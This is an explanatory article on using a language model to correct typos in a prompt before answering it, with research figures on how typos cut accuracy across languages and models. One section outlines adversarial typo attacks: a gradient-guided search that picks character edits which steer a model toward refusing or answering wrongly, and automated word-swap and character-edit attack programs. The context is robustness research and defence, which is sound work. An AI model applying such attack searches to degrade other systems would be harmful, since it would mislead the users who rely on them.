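# Using a language model to correct typos in its input before answering

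## What a two-pass repair pipeline does

A two-pass repair pipeline runs the same language model twice, first to correct what the user typed and then to answer the corrected copy. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, call this technique self-denoising, "noise" being researchers' general word for corruption in an input. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, used GPT-4 to screen 500 inputs from real users and found typing errors, grammatical mistakes or unrelated content in more than 40% of them. Models can often answer such text, but less accurately, and cleaning it first is one remedy.

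### From typed question to answer

Suppose someone types "Which of these drugs is nto safe in pregnancy?" above a short list of medicines. The software around the model first puts an instruction before the question, such as "Correct any typing errors in this text and return only the corrected text", and runs the model. This run, the repair pass, should return "Which of these drugs is not safe in pregnancy?" The software then replaces the original text with the repaired text, adds a different instruction that asks for an answer, and runs the model again. Unless the designer displays the repaired text, the user sees only the output of this second run, the answer pass.

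Language models process text as tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as letters. A common word such as "not" is usually a single token. Few misspellings have their own token, so the tokenizer splits the rest into smaller pieces, and "nto" may become "n" followed by "to". Wang and colleagues attribute part of the harm from typos to this splitting. The repair pass receives the same split words. The pipeline is based on the assumption that restoring the wording is easier than answering the question, and that the answer pass will do better with ordinary tokens.

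In symbols, with x for the text as typed, D for the repair (or "denoising") step and f for the task:

answer = f(D(x))

*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this notation within a larger scheme that masks words in many copies of the input and takes a vote. D and f are the same model, M, given different prompts, so the formula expands to M(answer prompt, M(repair prompt, x)). This requires no training or access to the model's parameters, so it suits models that companies offer only as an online service.

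The answer pass receives only D(x), so it has no access to anything the repair pass loses. Some designs avoid this, such as the two-step version of *Rephrase and Respond* (2023), which gives the second run both the original question and the reworded one, or f(x, D(x)) in the same notation. In *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), hiding the original problem from the stages of a four-stage pipeline lowered gemma-3-12B's accuracy on mathematics problems by 40.5 percentage points. A repair pass should cause a much smaller loss because it passes on nearly the whole text, but the loss arises at the same point, when a later stage works without the original.

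### Spelling correctors, self-revision and the origins of the method

A conventional spelling corrector can also sit in front of a model. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a word recogniser W before a text classifier C. Their combination, C∘W, has the same form as f(D(x)) but uses two different models. They trained W separately, so they could reuse it for several tasks. W returned one word for each word it received, from a vocabulary of 10,000. For a word outside that vocabulary, it could leave the word unchanged, substitute a neutral word such as "a", or use a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary. The neutral-word version overcorrected, a problem that predates language-model repair. On 200 pairs of sentences without typos, it lowered accuracy at detecting paraphrases from 89% to 84%, because W replaced names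 that were already correct.

A language model used as D has a much larger vocabulary and far more context to draw on. It can also drop a word, add one or rephrase the sentence, because the design doesn't require one output word for each input word.

Repair corrects the question before the model answers it. A model that revises its own answer instead runs f on the misspelt text first, and a later run inspects the result. If the typo misled the first run, the mistake is now part of a fluent answer, and the question beside it still contains the typo. Later stages also often leave earlier output unchanged. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which covers multi-stage pipelines in general, reports that a later stage detected something to revise between 1.3% and 21% of the time across comparable set-ups, and close to 0% of the time on tasks that were easy for the model.

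The method grew out of work on protecting classifiers. Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2019 that one well-chosen character edit could cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and that their word recogniser brought it back to 75%. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a custom-trained denoiser in front of existing image classifiers. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues dropped the separate denoiser and had the language model denoise the input itself. In 2024, *Frustratingly Simple Prompting-based Text Denoising* used GPT-3.5 to clean up essays, and *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* extended mask-filling to defend against attacks on a chatbot's safety rules. The same year, Wang and colleagues tested repairing the input before answering, which they called "re-pass", on typos and other errors.

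### Three outcomes of a repair

Suppose the list in the drug question contains amoxicillin, an antibiotic that doctors commonly prescribe during pregnancy, and isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. If the repair pass returns "not safe", a competent answer pass will correctly name isotretinoin.

The repair pass may instead return the question with "nto" still in it. The answering pass then receives the same input it would have had without the extra run. Often that does no harm. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied five pretrained models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, which sometimes gave the right output even when the input contained deletions, replacements or misspellings. They found that a model's early layers produce repair-like effects at the damaged words, and later layers carry those effects towards the output. An ordinary single run therefore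 already includes some repair, and a separate repair pass is worth running only for the typos that this internal recovery misses.

The third possibility is worse. The repair pass treats "nto" as a stray fragment, drops it, and returns "Which of these drugs is safe in pregnancy?" The answer pass correctly answers that question with amoxicillin. The user, who wanted to know which drug to avoid, concludes that amoxicillin is dangerous and isotretinoin is fine. The repaired question reads well and the answer fits it, so neither shows any sign of an error, and the user never sees the repaired question and so can't spot the missing word. A clumsier repair, such as "is into safe", would at least have left a broken sentence for somebody to notice.

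A repair can read well and still change the question. The drug case is invented, but models do lose content in practice. Wang and colleagues print an example in which Llama-2-7B-Chat received a garbled question about an American firm moving a factory to Brazil. The model kept the opening statement but dropped the question about GDP that followed. A missing question is easy to spot, but a missing "not" is much harder. An accuracy score can't show whether a wrong answer came from a surviving typo or a changed question, since it counts both as wrong.

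### Kinds of typo

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts typing errors into four kinds, following earlier work.

| Kind | What happens at the keyboard | "pregnancy" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A finger hits a neighbouring key | pregnamcy |
| Insertion | A finger catches an extra key along with the right one | pregnancvy |
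| Deletion | The typist misses a key | pregnncy |
| Transposition | Two adjacent letters change places, often because the hands fall out of step | pregnacny |

"Nto" is a transposition of "not". On a standard English keyboard, the right hand types "o" and the left hand types "t", so the letters swap if the left hand types too early. Other slips, called real-word errors, produce another valid word, as when "not" becomes "now" or "no". A dictionary check can't catch these, so a corrector can detect them only from the surrounding sentence.

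The four kinds of typo suit alphabetic keyboards. Japanese writers usually type sounds and let software convert them into characters, so they can also end up with the wrong character for the right sound. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), these homophone errors lowered average accuracy by only 0.004, from 0.609, whereas replacing characters lowered it substantially.

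Researchers rarely have enough natural typos, so they generate them at a chosen rate, usually the share of words to corrupt. The drug question has one typo in nine words, or about 11%. Zhao and colleagues' generator picks words in proportion to the square root of their length, so "pregnancy" is about 1.7 times as likely to be chosen as "not". It also bases its typos on the keyboard layout. Human judges found on average 10 of 15 of its English sentences natural, against 4.8 of 15 for a version that ignored the layout, and models performed better on the natural-looking typos. Tests that use random typos may therefore overstate the harm that real typos do.

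They may also understate it, because test designers tend to leave the most important words unaltered. Zhao and colleagues left numbers alone so that a maths problem kept its quantities. Pruthi and colleagues left words of fewer than four letters alone, so "nto" could never have occurred in their tests. Agrawal and colleagues exempted stop words, the small grammatical words; standard lists of these usually include "not". These exemptions are sensible for a benchmark that needs a stable right answer, but they make good scores weak evidence about the drug question.

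Unlike an accidental typo, an adversarial typo is chosen by a person or program because it does damage. Pruthi and colleagues, for example, tried every permitted edit to a sentence until one flipped the classifier's verdict. Results from such a search are close to a worst case, so they are a poor guide to the harm done by ordinary typos. Terms in this area are used loosely. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies "adversarial prompt" to both accidental slips and deliberate attacks. Some attacks reword the prompt instead of misspelling it, such as the one in Agrawal and colleagues that turns "Evaluate the sentiment" into "Estimating the emotion", so an average over both kinds of attack is a weaker measure of the effect of typos than it appears.

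The effect of a typo and the way to repair it also depend on which part of the input contains it. Zhu and colleagues write an input as [P, x], where P is a fixed instruction such as "Classify this review as positive or negative" and x is the individual item. (Their x covers only the item, whereas the x in f(D(x)) stands for any text sent for repair.) A typo in P affects every item the system processes, while a typo in x affects only that item. Agrawal and colleagues corrupt and repair only the instruction, and Zhao and colleagues corrupt only the items. A developer can repair a fixed instruction once, read the result and keep it, but the pipeline has to repair each new user question as it arrives, usually with nobody checking.

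### Measuring the damage

The usual yardstick is the performance drop rate, or PDR, which Zhu and colleagues introduced because models and tests start from such different levels of accuracy that plain differences in points compare badly:

PDR = 1 − (accuracy on corrupted input ÷ accuracy on clean input)

If typos lower a model's accuracy from 80% to 72%, the PDR is 1 − 72/80 = 0.10, meaning the model has lost a tenth of its accuracy. A defence that lowers the PDR to 0.04 improves it by 60%. If clean accuracy stays at 80%, the defended system scores 76.8% on the corrupted questions, so the 60% improvement recovers 4.8 of the 8 lost points, or fewer than five questions in a hundred. A negative PDR means that accuracy rose under corruption, which does happen.

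Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, object that PDR is asymmetric. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a PDR of 0.875, while the reverse change gives −7, and a rise from a clean score of zero has no defined PDR. The problem is worst when researchers compute PDR for each question and then average the results, because the clean score is zero whenever the model gets the original question wrong. Zhu and colleagues mostly avoid this by adding up scores over a whole dataset before dividing. PDR can also use scores other than accuracy. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) uses ROUGE-L, which measures how far generated text overlaps with a reference text, so its PDRs are not directly comparable with those from multiple-choice tests.

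The denominator of the PDR, accuracy on clean questions, needs the most care when the defence is a repair pipeline. Agrawal and colleagues measure it with the defence switched on, so a repair pass that damages clean questions lowers the denominator and makes the PDR look better. Suppose that repair cuts clean accuracy from 80% to 75% and leaves accuracy on misspelt questions at 72%. The PDR falls from 0.10 to 0.04, the same 60% improvement as before, although the pipeline answers no more of the misspelt questions correctly and fewer of the clean ones. Agrawal and colleagues report that clean accuracy barely moved in their own tests. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 lost 3.8 points on clean questions after "correcting" them, so a repair pipeline's PDR means little without its clean accuracy.

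## What typos do to a model and how much accuracy they cost

Correcting typos can recover only the accuracy lost to them. If a model answers 80% of clean questions correctly and 77% of misspelt ones, correction can gain at most three percentage points, and in practice it gains less. The gap varies with the language, the task, the model and the number of typos, and it is often small in English.

### How one wrong letter changes the tokens

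A typo first affects how the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which happens before the model processes it. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token. An extra "e" turns it into "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers that training has tuned to the token's usual contexts. The vector for "young" reflects many sentences about youth. The vector for "you" reflects a pronoun, and "neg" probably occurs most often at the start of words such as "negative". Neither fragment relates to age, so the model has to recover the meaning from their combination and the surrounding words.

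Wang and colleagues found some indirect support for the tokenization explanation when they compared several kinds of noise. Errors typical of text-scanning software, which confuses letters that look alike, lowered accuracy more than speech-recognition errors at a similar rate. Speech recognition tends to output a wrong but correctly spelled word, which keeps its own token, while a misread letter splits the word into several tokens, much as a typo does. Scanning errors are also rarer in training data, so tokenization may not explain the whole difference.

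A single typo can do more damage in other writing systems than in English. Korean groups letters, called jamo, into one block per syllable, and typists enter the jamo one at a time. Omitting the last consonant of "gam" leaves "ga", another valid syllable that no simple check will flag. Swapping two jamo can break the block and leave loose letters, which Korean tokenizers handle badly. In Japanese, someone who means "sanka" (participation) but types "sanak" may get two unrelated characters and a stray "k" from the conversion software. The result contains nothing of the intended word, whereas a misspelt English word usually keeps most of its letters.

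### How models repair typos internally

Models often recover from this damage within a single run. Garg and Beck traced the recovery to whole layers. Tsuji and colleagues looked for the individual components responsible. They gave ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters a dictionary definition and asked for the word, so that "a young swan" should produce "cygnet". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly, so every model started at 100%. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important token of each definition. Eight models still answered at least 90% correctly. The smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, fell to 69%.

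To find the neurons involved, Tsuji and colleagues measured how strongly each one responded to three versions of the same definition. One was clean and one contained the typo. The third had the correct spelling but an unusual split, such as "y" and "oung", with as many tokens as the typo version. They scored each neuron as follows:

typo score = response to typo − max(response to clean text, response to split text)

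The split version is a control. Without it, the score would also pick out neurons that respond to any word split into several pieces. The researchers called the top 0.5% "typo neurons". Many of these were in the early layers in Gemma 2 and in the late layers in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and all the models had plenty in the middle layers. The researchers interpret this to mean that early and late layers repair a word using its neighbouring tokens, while middle layers use the wider context.

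They then set the outputs of the typo neurons to zero and compared the result with doing the same to an equal number of random neurons. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the ten models.

| Model | Typo input, nothing off | Typo input, random neurons off | Typo input, typo neurons off | Clean input, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69 | 61 | 46 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86 | 87 | 73 | 84 |
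| Gemma 2 27B | 95 | 94 | 91 | 96 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96 | 96 | 85 | 93 |

The typo neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but they also matter for clean text. In seven of the ten models, switching them off lowered accuracy by at least as many points on clean definitions as on misspelt ones. They look more like general-purpose language neurons that also help with typos than a built-in spelling corrector. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo merely disturbs.

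The results for attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, are inconclusive. Switching off 1.5% of the heads in Gemma 2 27B left accuracy on misspelt definitions at 67% when the researchers chose "typo heads" and 33% when they chose heads at random. In Qwen 2.5 3B the order reversed, with 41% for typo heads and 88% for random ones. In the Llama models, accuracy fell below 20% either way. The researchers ran each experiment once, so a single vital head in the random selection could have decided the comparison.

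This means that in a two-pass pipeline, the repair pass processes the same broken tokens with the same mechanisms as a direct answer would. A separate repair pass may still help because it only has to restore the text, and the answer pass then starts from ordinary tokens.

### Accuracy lost across 12 languages

Zhao and colleagues released their typo generator, MulTypo, in October 2025 and revised the study in 2026. They tested nine open base models from the Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned version of each. The tests covered 12 languages, with typos in 10%, 40% or 70% of words. Human judges found the text much less natural at the higher rates, so the 10% results are the best guide to ordinary typing.

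The table gives those results for the instruction-tuned models, averaged over tasks and languages. The relative drop is the PDR, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Score with 10% typos | Relative drop | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 21.5 | 9.9% | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.5 | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.1 | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 16.3 | 9.5% | 1.7 |
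| OLMo 2 7B | 29.2 | 7.9% | 2.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 36.8 | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 27.9 | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.5 | 8.2% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2 | 5.7% | 2.9 |

The smallest and largest Gemma models lose almost the same number of points to typos. The relative drop falls from 9.9% to 3.7% as the models grow, but mainly because the larger model's clean score is higher, not because it is much more robust. A perfect repair pass could recover between about 1.7 and 4 points here, whatever the size of the model.

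These averages combine tasks that typos affected very differently. Typos did little harm in natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Qwen's score barely changed at a 10% typo rate, and OLMo lost fewer than 10 points even at 70%. Accuracy fell far more on school-level maths problems, where the instruction-tuned Gemma models dropped from around 48% to 33% at a 40% typo rate. A likely reason is that a model can classify a pair of sentences from their gist, but will get a calculation wrong if it misunderstands a single relation between quantities. Zhao and colleagues also capped maths answers at 200 tokens, which may have exaggerated the loss, because a model that uses some of those tokens to work out a garbled question has fewer left for the arithmetic.

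Models handled typos better when translating from English than into it, and the gap was widest for languages such as Armenian and Georgian. The typos were always in the source text, so this compares misspelt English with misspelt text in another language.

The effect of typos also varies by language. At a 10% typo rate, Gemma's average English score rose by 2.0%, while its Russian score fell by 11.9%. Qwen lost 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali, but it lost less in French and German than in English. These figures suggest that correcting typos first would recover almost no accuracy on average for a service whose users write to a Gemma model in English. A Bengali service using Qwen has much more to gain, provided that the model can also correct Bengali.

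Instruction tuning and worked examples, two simple alternatives to correcting typos, didn't help. Instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models but often lost as much accuracy to typos, or more. Adding worked examples to the prompt barely changed the gap in accuracy between clean and misspelt questions.

MulTypo never alters numbers, whether written as digits or as words, so its maths results only measure the harm from typos in the surrounding text. It might turn "A baker sells 16 loaves" into "A bkaer sells 16 loaves", but never into "A baker sells 17 loaves". Real typing produces both kinds of error. The second kind leaves a well-formed problem with a different answer, and neither a repair pass nor the answering model has any basis for restoring the 16. Wrong quantities therefore cause further losses beyond those measured, and most of these can't be repaired.

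The source of the typos also affects the results. Zhao and colleagues compared three sources on Gemma 3 4B, using maths problems in four languages. At a realistic 10% rate, the model scored about the same with MulTypo's errors (53.8%) as with errors from Wikipedia's edit history (53.3%), but only 46.9% with random errors that ignored the keyboard. At 70%, the scores were 38.8%, 16.4% and 12.0% respectively. The Wikipedia collection also contains words that editors replaced with ones that mean something different, which may account for part of its effect.

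### Korean and Japanese

Korean typos can lower accuracy more than the MulTypo averages suggest. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, corrupted 5% to 25% of the syllables in 35,030 four-choice questions from Korean examinations and left the answer choices intact. They tested four models of up to 7.8 billion parameters in August 2026. At the highest rate, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B lost up to 10.0 points from a clean score of 47.2%, and Qwen3-4B lost up to 7.0 from 50.5%. Guessing would score 25%, so a 10-point loss removes nearly half of the EXAONE model's advantage over chance. Deleting spaces makes Korean harder for people to read, but it lowered the models' accuracy by at most 0.3 points on average.

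Accuracy again fell more on maths. When Lee and Lee replaced jamo with neighbouring ones, Qwen3-4B lost 3.7 points on the exam questions, averaged over the five rates, and 7.4 points on a set of maths problems. Their generator changes only Korean syllables, so digits stayed intact in this test too. Running a Korean grammar corrector first gave little or no reliable benefit, although a simple classifier could detect typos from the models' internal states.

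*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (October 2026) covers 11 models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. Their average accuracy was 60.9% on clean questions. It fell by 4.7 points when the typist swapped two keystrokes and by 6.7 points when the typist hit a wrong key. Both errors occurred before software converted the keystrokes into characters. Typing an English word with the Japanese converter left on did not change average accuracy, even though it can turn "tanh" into a mixture of scripts.

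The losses were larger on commonsense questions, where wrong-key typos lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 73.0%. These questions tend to be short, and each received at least one typo, so a single typo could remove much of the context. The test used only 384 questions, 128 from each of three benchmarks, so a one-point difference for a single model is only about four questions and means little. But the drop on commonsense questions appeared in all 11 models.

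### Adversarial typos

Older experiments with deliberately harmful typos produced much larger losses in accuracy. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that uses the model's gradients to find the words that most influence its output. The program tries a batch of small errors in those words: a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space. It keeps whichever edit makes the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question" most likely, then repeats the process from the edited question. In one example, "yar" for "year" and "haas" for "has" led a model to confuse the novels somebody wrote this year with those from last year.

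The table shows accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after one to eight of these edits.

| Model | Clean | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 15.1 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 27.3 | 21.8 | 19.7 | 14.7 | 10.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 26.4 | 22.5 |
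| Mixtral-8×7B | 68.5 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 72 | 68 | 66 | 62 | 58 |

Mistral-7B gave less than half as many correct answers after eight edits. Gan and colleagues searched for the most harmful typos separately for each of the four smallest models, but they tested the three largest on questions optimised against Mistral-7B. The scores in the lower rows therefore measure how well an attack on one model carries over to another, and they aren't a fair test of whether large models resist such attacks better. An attack aimed directly at the large models could have done more damage.

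Random typos did far less harm than typos chosen to attack the model. Four random edits lowered Mistral-7B's GSM8K score from 43.7% to 39.2%, while four chosen edits lowered it to 27.1%. Random edits lowered Vicuna-33B's score by 0.8 points and chosen ones by 11.8. Gemma-7B scored slightly higher with random edits than with none. Gan and colleagues do not allow doubled characters in numbers but mention no such rule for their other edits, so a few of the attacks may have changed a quantity in the problem.

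### Whether larger models are more robust

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models handle typos better. Tsuji and colleagues found that larger models kept more of their correct answers. In the Gemma 2 family, the share kept rose from 86% at 2 billion parameters to 95% at 27 billion. Zhao and colleagues found smaller relative drops in larger Gemma and OLMo models, and reported that the 8B Qwen3 model held up better than the 1.7B and 4B versions on AIME, a set of competition maths problems. But in their main results, the 4B Qwen3 model had a larger relative drop than the 1.7B model. Lee and Lee found that EXAONE-7.8B lost more than EXAONE-2.4B when jamo (Korean letters) were swapped, and concluded that larger size doesn't protect a model.

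Part of the conflict comes from how people measure robustness. A weak model answers many multiple-choice questions by guessing, and a typo can't make a guess worse. In the Japanese study, wrong-key typos lowered the accuracy of the 0.5B Sarashina model by 2.1 points and that of the 3B version by 6.0, which makes the smaller model look more robust. But the smaller model scored only 35.2% on clean questions, while the larger one scored 69.8%. Guessing alone would score 25% on four-choice questions. The smaller model lost about a fifth of its accuracy above that level, and the larger one lost about an eighth.

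With the same correction, the two EXAONE models look nearly equal in their sensitivity to typos. The 2.4B model lost 17% of its advantage over chance and the 7.8B model lost 16% when a wrong jamo replaced the right one, and both lost about 18% when the final consonant was missing. Only transposed jamo clearly hurt the larger model more, at 26% against 21%. The Korean results therefore support the claim that tripling the size brought little protection, but they are weak evidence that larger models are more fragile.

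Tsuji and colleagues avoided the guessing problem by starting every model at 100% on an open-ended task, which makes theirs the cleanest of these comparisons. But they picked the definitions on which each model gave the correct word the highest probability. A larger model may have started with higher probabilities, which a typo could lower without changing the answer. The safest reading is that a larger model is less likely to lose any particular correct answer to a typo but has more of them to lose, so the accuracy that typo correction could recover does not necessarily shrink with model size.

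Most of these models are small by the standards of 2026. Lee and Lee also tested two larger ones, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507, on the same Korean exam questions. In both, jamo errors again reduced accuracy more than missing spaces did. Lee and Lee show the accuracies only in a chart, and argue that models' vulnerability to Korean typos isn't due to limited scale. The similar ranking of typo types isn't enough to establish this, because a model could have the same ranking but lose much less accuracy. The results do show that typos still reduce accuracy at 235 billion parameters, at least in Korean and at typo rates of up to a quarter of all syllables.

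### How often real prompts contain typos

The value of repair also depends on how many prompts need it. Wang and colleagues found that more than 40% of inputs from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, contained typos, grammatical mistakes or unrelated content. The share with typos must be lower, unless nearly all of those inputs contained one. The figure also doesn't measure severity, since a 200-word prompt with one typo, a rate of 0.5%, counts the same as a badly garbled sentence.

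Some of this noise does little harm. In tests on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues found that grammatical mistakes lowered accuracy less than the other kinds of noise, probably because training data contains so many of them. Lee and Lee examined 729,755 real Korean input errors and found that 43.5% of the keyboard errors involved a missing space, which hardly affected their models. Errors that did more damage in their tests were also common. 39.5% involved a wrong jamo and 19.6% a missing final consonant, with some errors counted in more than one category.

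Suppose that 40% of prompts contain typos, and that typos lower accuracy on those prompts by four points, the largest drop in the MulTypo table. A perfect repair pass would then raise accuracy over all prompts by 1.6 points. But suppose the pass also lowers accuracy on clean prompts by 3.8 points, as happened when Wang and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 "correct" them. Because clean prompts are 60% of the total, that would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, leaving it worse than with no repair. These figures come from different models and tests, so the result is only a rough guide. Still, in ordinary use, where most prompts are clean, a repair pass has to leave correct text alone almost every time to improve overall accuracy.

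## How the repair pass is prompted, repeated and trained

A designer can try to improve a repair pass by rewording the prompt, running the repair several times, or training the model on the task. Agrawal and colleagues tried all of these in 2025 and compared them with three methods that work differently. They repaired only the fixed instruction, not the text a user would type. In 2024, Wang and colleagues repaired the questions, with much weaker results.

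### The repair prompt

Agrawal and colleagues' prompt begins with an instruction to return the original form of a sentence that an attacker may have altered. It then lists words the model must not change and forbids any output except the sentence. Such a list can protect the permitted answers in a classification instruction. If the repair changed "positive" to "favourable", the answer pass might return a label that the scoring program doesn't recognise.

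The prompt then includes three examples, each pairing a corrupted instruction with its clean original. One corrupted version begins "Uncovering whether the made coupling of condemns revealed entailment", and its original begins "Identify whether the given pair of sentences demonstrates entailment". An attack program had swapped words for rough synonyms without regard to context, which is how "sentences" became "condemns". All three examples contain swapped words but no misspellings. They all come from one natural language inference dataset because they gave better validation results than examples from a mixture of tasks.

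Worked examples also helped when Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo correct 500 English sentences. Human graders accepted a correction if it was grammatical and kept the meaning. They accepted 92.4% of the corrections made without examples in the prompt and 94.6% of those made with them. The model rewrote longer sentences more often, which is a concern for paragraph-length prompts.

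Examples can even determine whether a model attempts a repair. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted an invisible character after every visible one in school maths problems. Llama 3.1 70B tried to write out a cleaned version of the problem in about 5% of responses when the prompt didn't mention the noise. An instruction to remove the noise raised this to 26.8%, and one worked example raised it to 100%. These figures include faulty attempts.

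Agrawal and colleagues' prompt has no rule about making the smallest possible change. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) includes such a rule in its prompt for correcting single responses in a psychology study. The model must also return only the corrected response, without quotation marks or comments, and keep the original if it is correct German, a correctly spelled proper name or, in most cases, a correct word in another language. The researchers developed the prompt on half of a sample of 1,000 trials and checked it against human corrections in the other half. A developer could test a repair prompt for user questions in the same way, as long as the sample also included plenty of questions without errors.

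The last setting is the decoding method, which is how the software chooses the next token from the probabilities the language model assigns to every possible token. Agrawal and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same repair each time.

### Repeating the repair

One run may fix only some of the errors. Given "Evaluane the sentiment of the given text and clahsify it", a model might restore "Evaluate" and miss "clahsify". Agrawal and colleagues therefore also tested an iterative version, which feeds each repaired text back into the same prompt. With x₀ for the original text and D for the repair step:

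xₖ₊₁ = D(xₖ)

The process stops when a round leaves the text unchanged (xₖ₊₁ = xₖ) or after five rounds. Under greedy decoding, running another round on unchanged text would return the same text, so stopping there loses nothing. The five-round limit ends any loop in which the model keeps switching between two wordings.

The text may stop changing at a version that is fluent but wrong. Each round receives only the previous round's output, so a word that the first round replaces wrongly will probably stay wrong.

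*Multi-stage Prompt Refinement for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another kind of repetition, in which each round corrects different errors. A small fine-tuned model sorts the errors in a prompt into three stages, and other small models then correct them. The first stage covers punctuation and capital letters, as in "what is the caPital of fRAnce?".

### Training a corrector

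Agrawal and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's own weights unchanged, to fine-tune each model to repair text. The training data was 2,882 pairs of corrupted and clean sequences, of which 2,530 were ordinary benchmark sentences and 352 were instructions. The fine-tuned corrector used the same prompt and worked examples as the untrained one, and the team ran it iteratively in their main comparison.

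None of the training pairs came from the datasets in the final test, but the attack programs that corrupted the training text included both of those used on the test instructions. The test therefore measures how well the corrector repairs new instructions corrupted by attacks it saw in training. The corrector could perform quite differently on human typos.

### The comparison with other methods

The test used two models, Llama 3 8B Instruct from 2024 and Flan-T5 Large, a 2022 model with about 0.8 billion parameters. The three classification tasks were to judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether a passage contains the answer to a question (QNLI), and whether a film review is positive or negative (SST-2). Each task had six instructions. Three only stated the task, and the other three also gave the model a role, such as "sentiment classifier".

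Two attack programs corrupted the instructions by trying many small changes and keeping those that lowered accuracy most. DeepWordBug changed characters, and TextFooler swapped whole words. Both left answer labels and stop words unchanged. The results therefore come from deliberate attacks on a handful of instructions, not from ordinary typos.

The three rival methods were:

- **Perplexity smoothing.** Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. The method hides the ten most influential words one after another, has a small model propose replacements, and keeps the versions that GPT-2, a model from 2019, finds most likely.
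- **Ensembling.** The model produces five repaired versions of the instruction, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. It then classifies each item under all five versions, and the majority label wins.
- **Representation alignment.** Training adjusts the model so that a corrupted instruction produces nearly the same internal vector as the clean one, halfway through the network for Llama 3. No repaired text is ever written out.

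Ensembling used the same repair prompt as the main method, so it is a variant of repair. Representation alignment used the same 2,882 training pairs as the fine-tuned corrector.

The table gives the performance drop rate (PDR) for each method, where lower is better. The "improvement" column is the reduction in average PDR relative to the undefended model, and the last column is percentage accuracy on clean instructions.

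| Method | PDR, word swaps | PDR, character edits | PDR, QNLI only | Improvement | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.174 | 0.077 | 0.140 | – | 80.1 |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.182 | 0.110 | 0.150 | −16.3% | 79.3 |
| Ensembling | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.094 | 33.3% | 80.0 |
| Representation alignment | 0.113 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 33.8% | 79.8 |
| One repair | 0.130 | 0.016 | 0.085 | 41.7% | 80.0 |
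| Repeated repair | 0.125 | 0.015 | 0.091 | 44.3% | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuned, repeated repair | 0.072 | 0.030 | 0.062 | 59.2% | 79.1 |

Perplexity smoothing did worse than no defence, probably because it favours common wording, and the most common word in a given position is often not the one the writer used. Ensembling reduced the harm from character edits, but less than a single greedy repair did. This is probably because the five versions are generated with some randomness, so some will be worse than the model's most probable repair.

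### The ranking for typos

The fine-tuned corrector has the best average, but a single repair by the untrained model works better on typos. On character edits, the single repair cut the PDR from 0.077 to 0.016 (79%), while the fine-tuned corrector cut it to 0.030 (61%). The fine-tuned corrector leads overall because of word swaps, where it cut the PDR by 59%, compared with 25% for the single repair. The 59.2% figure is therefore not a good reason to choose fine-tuning for correcting typos.

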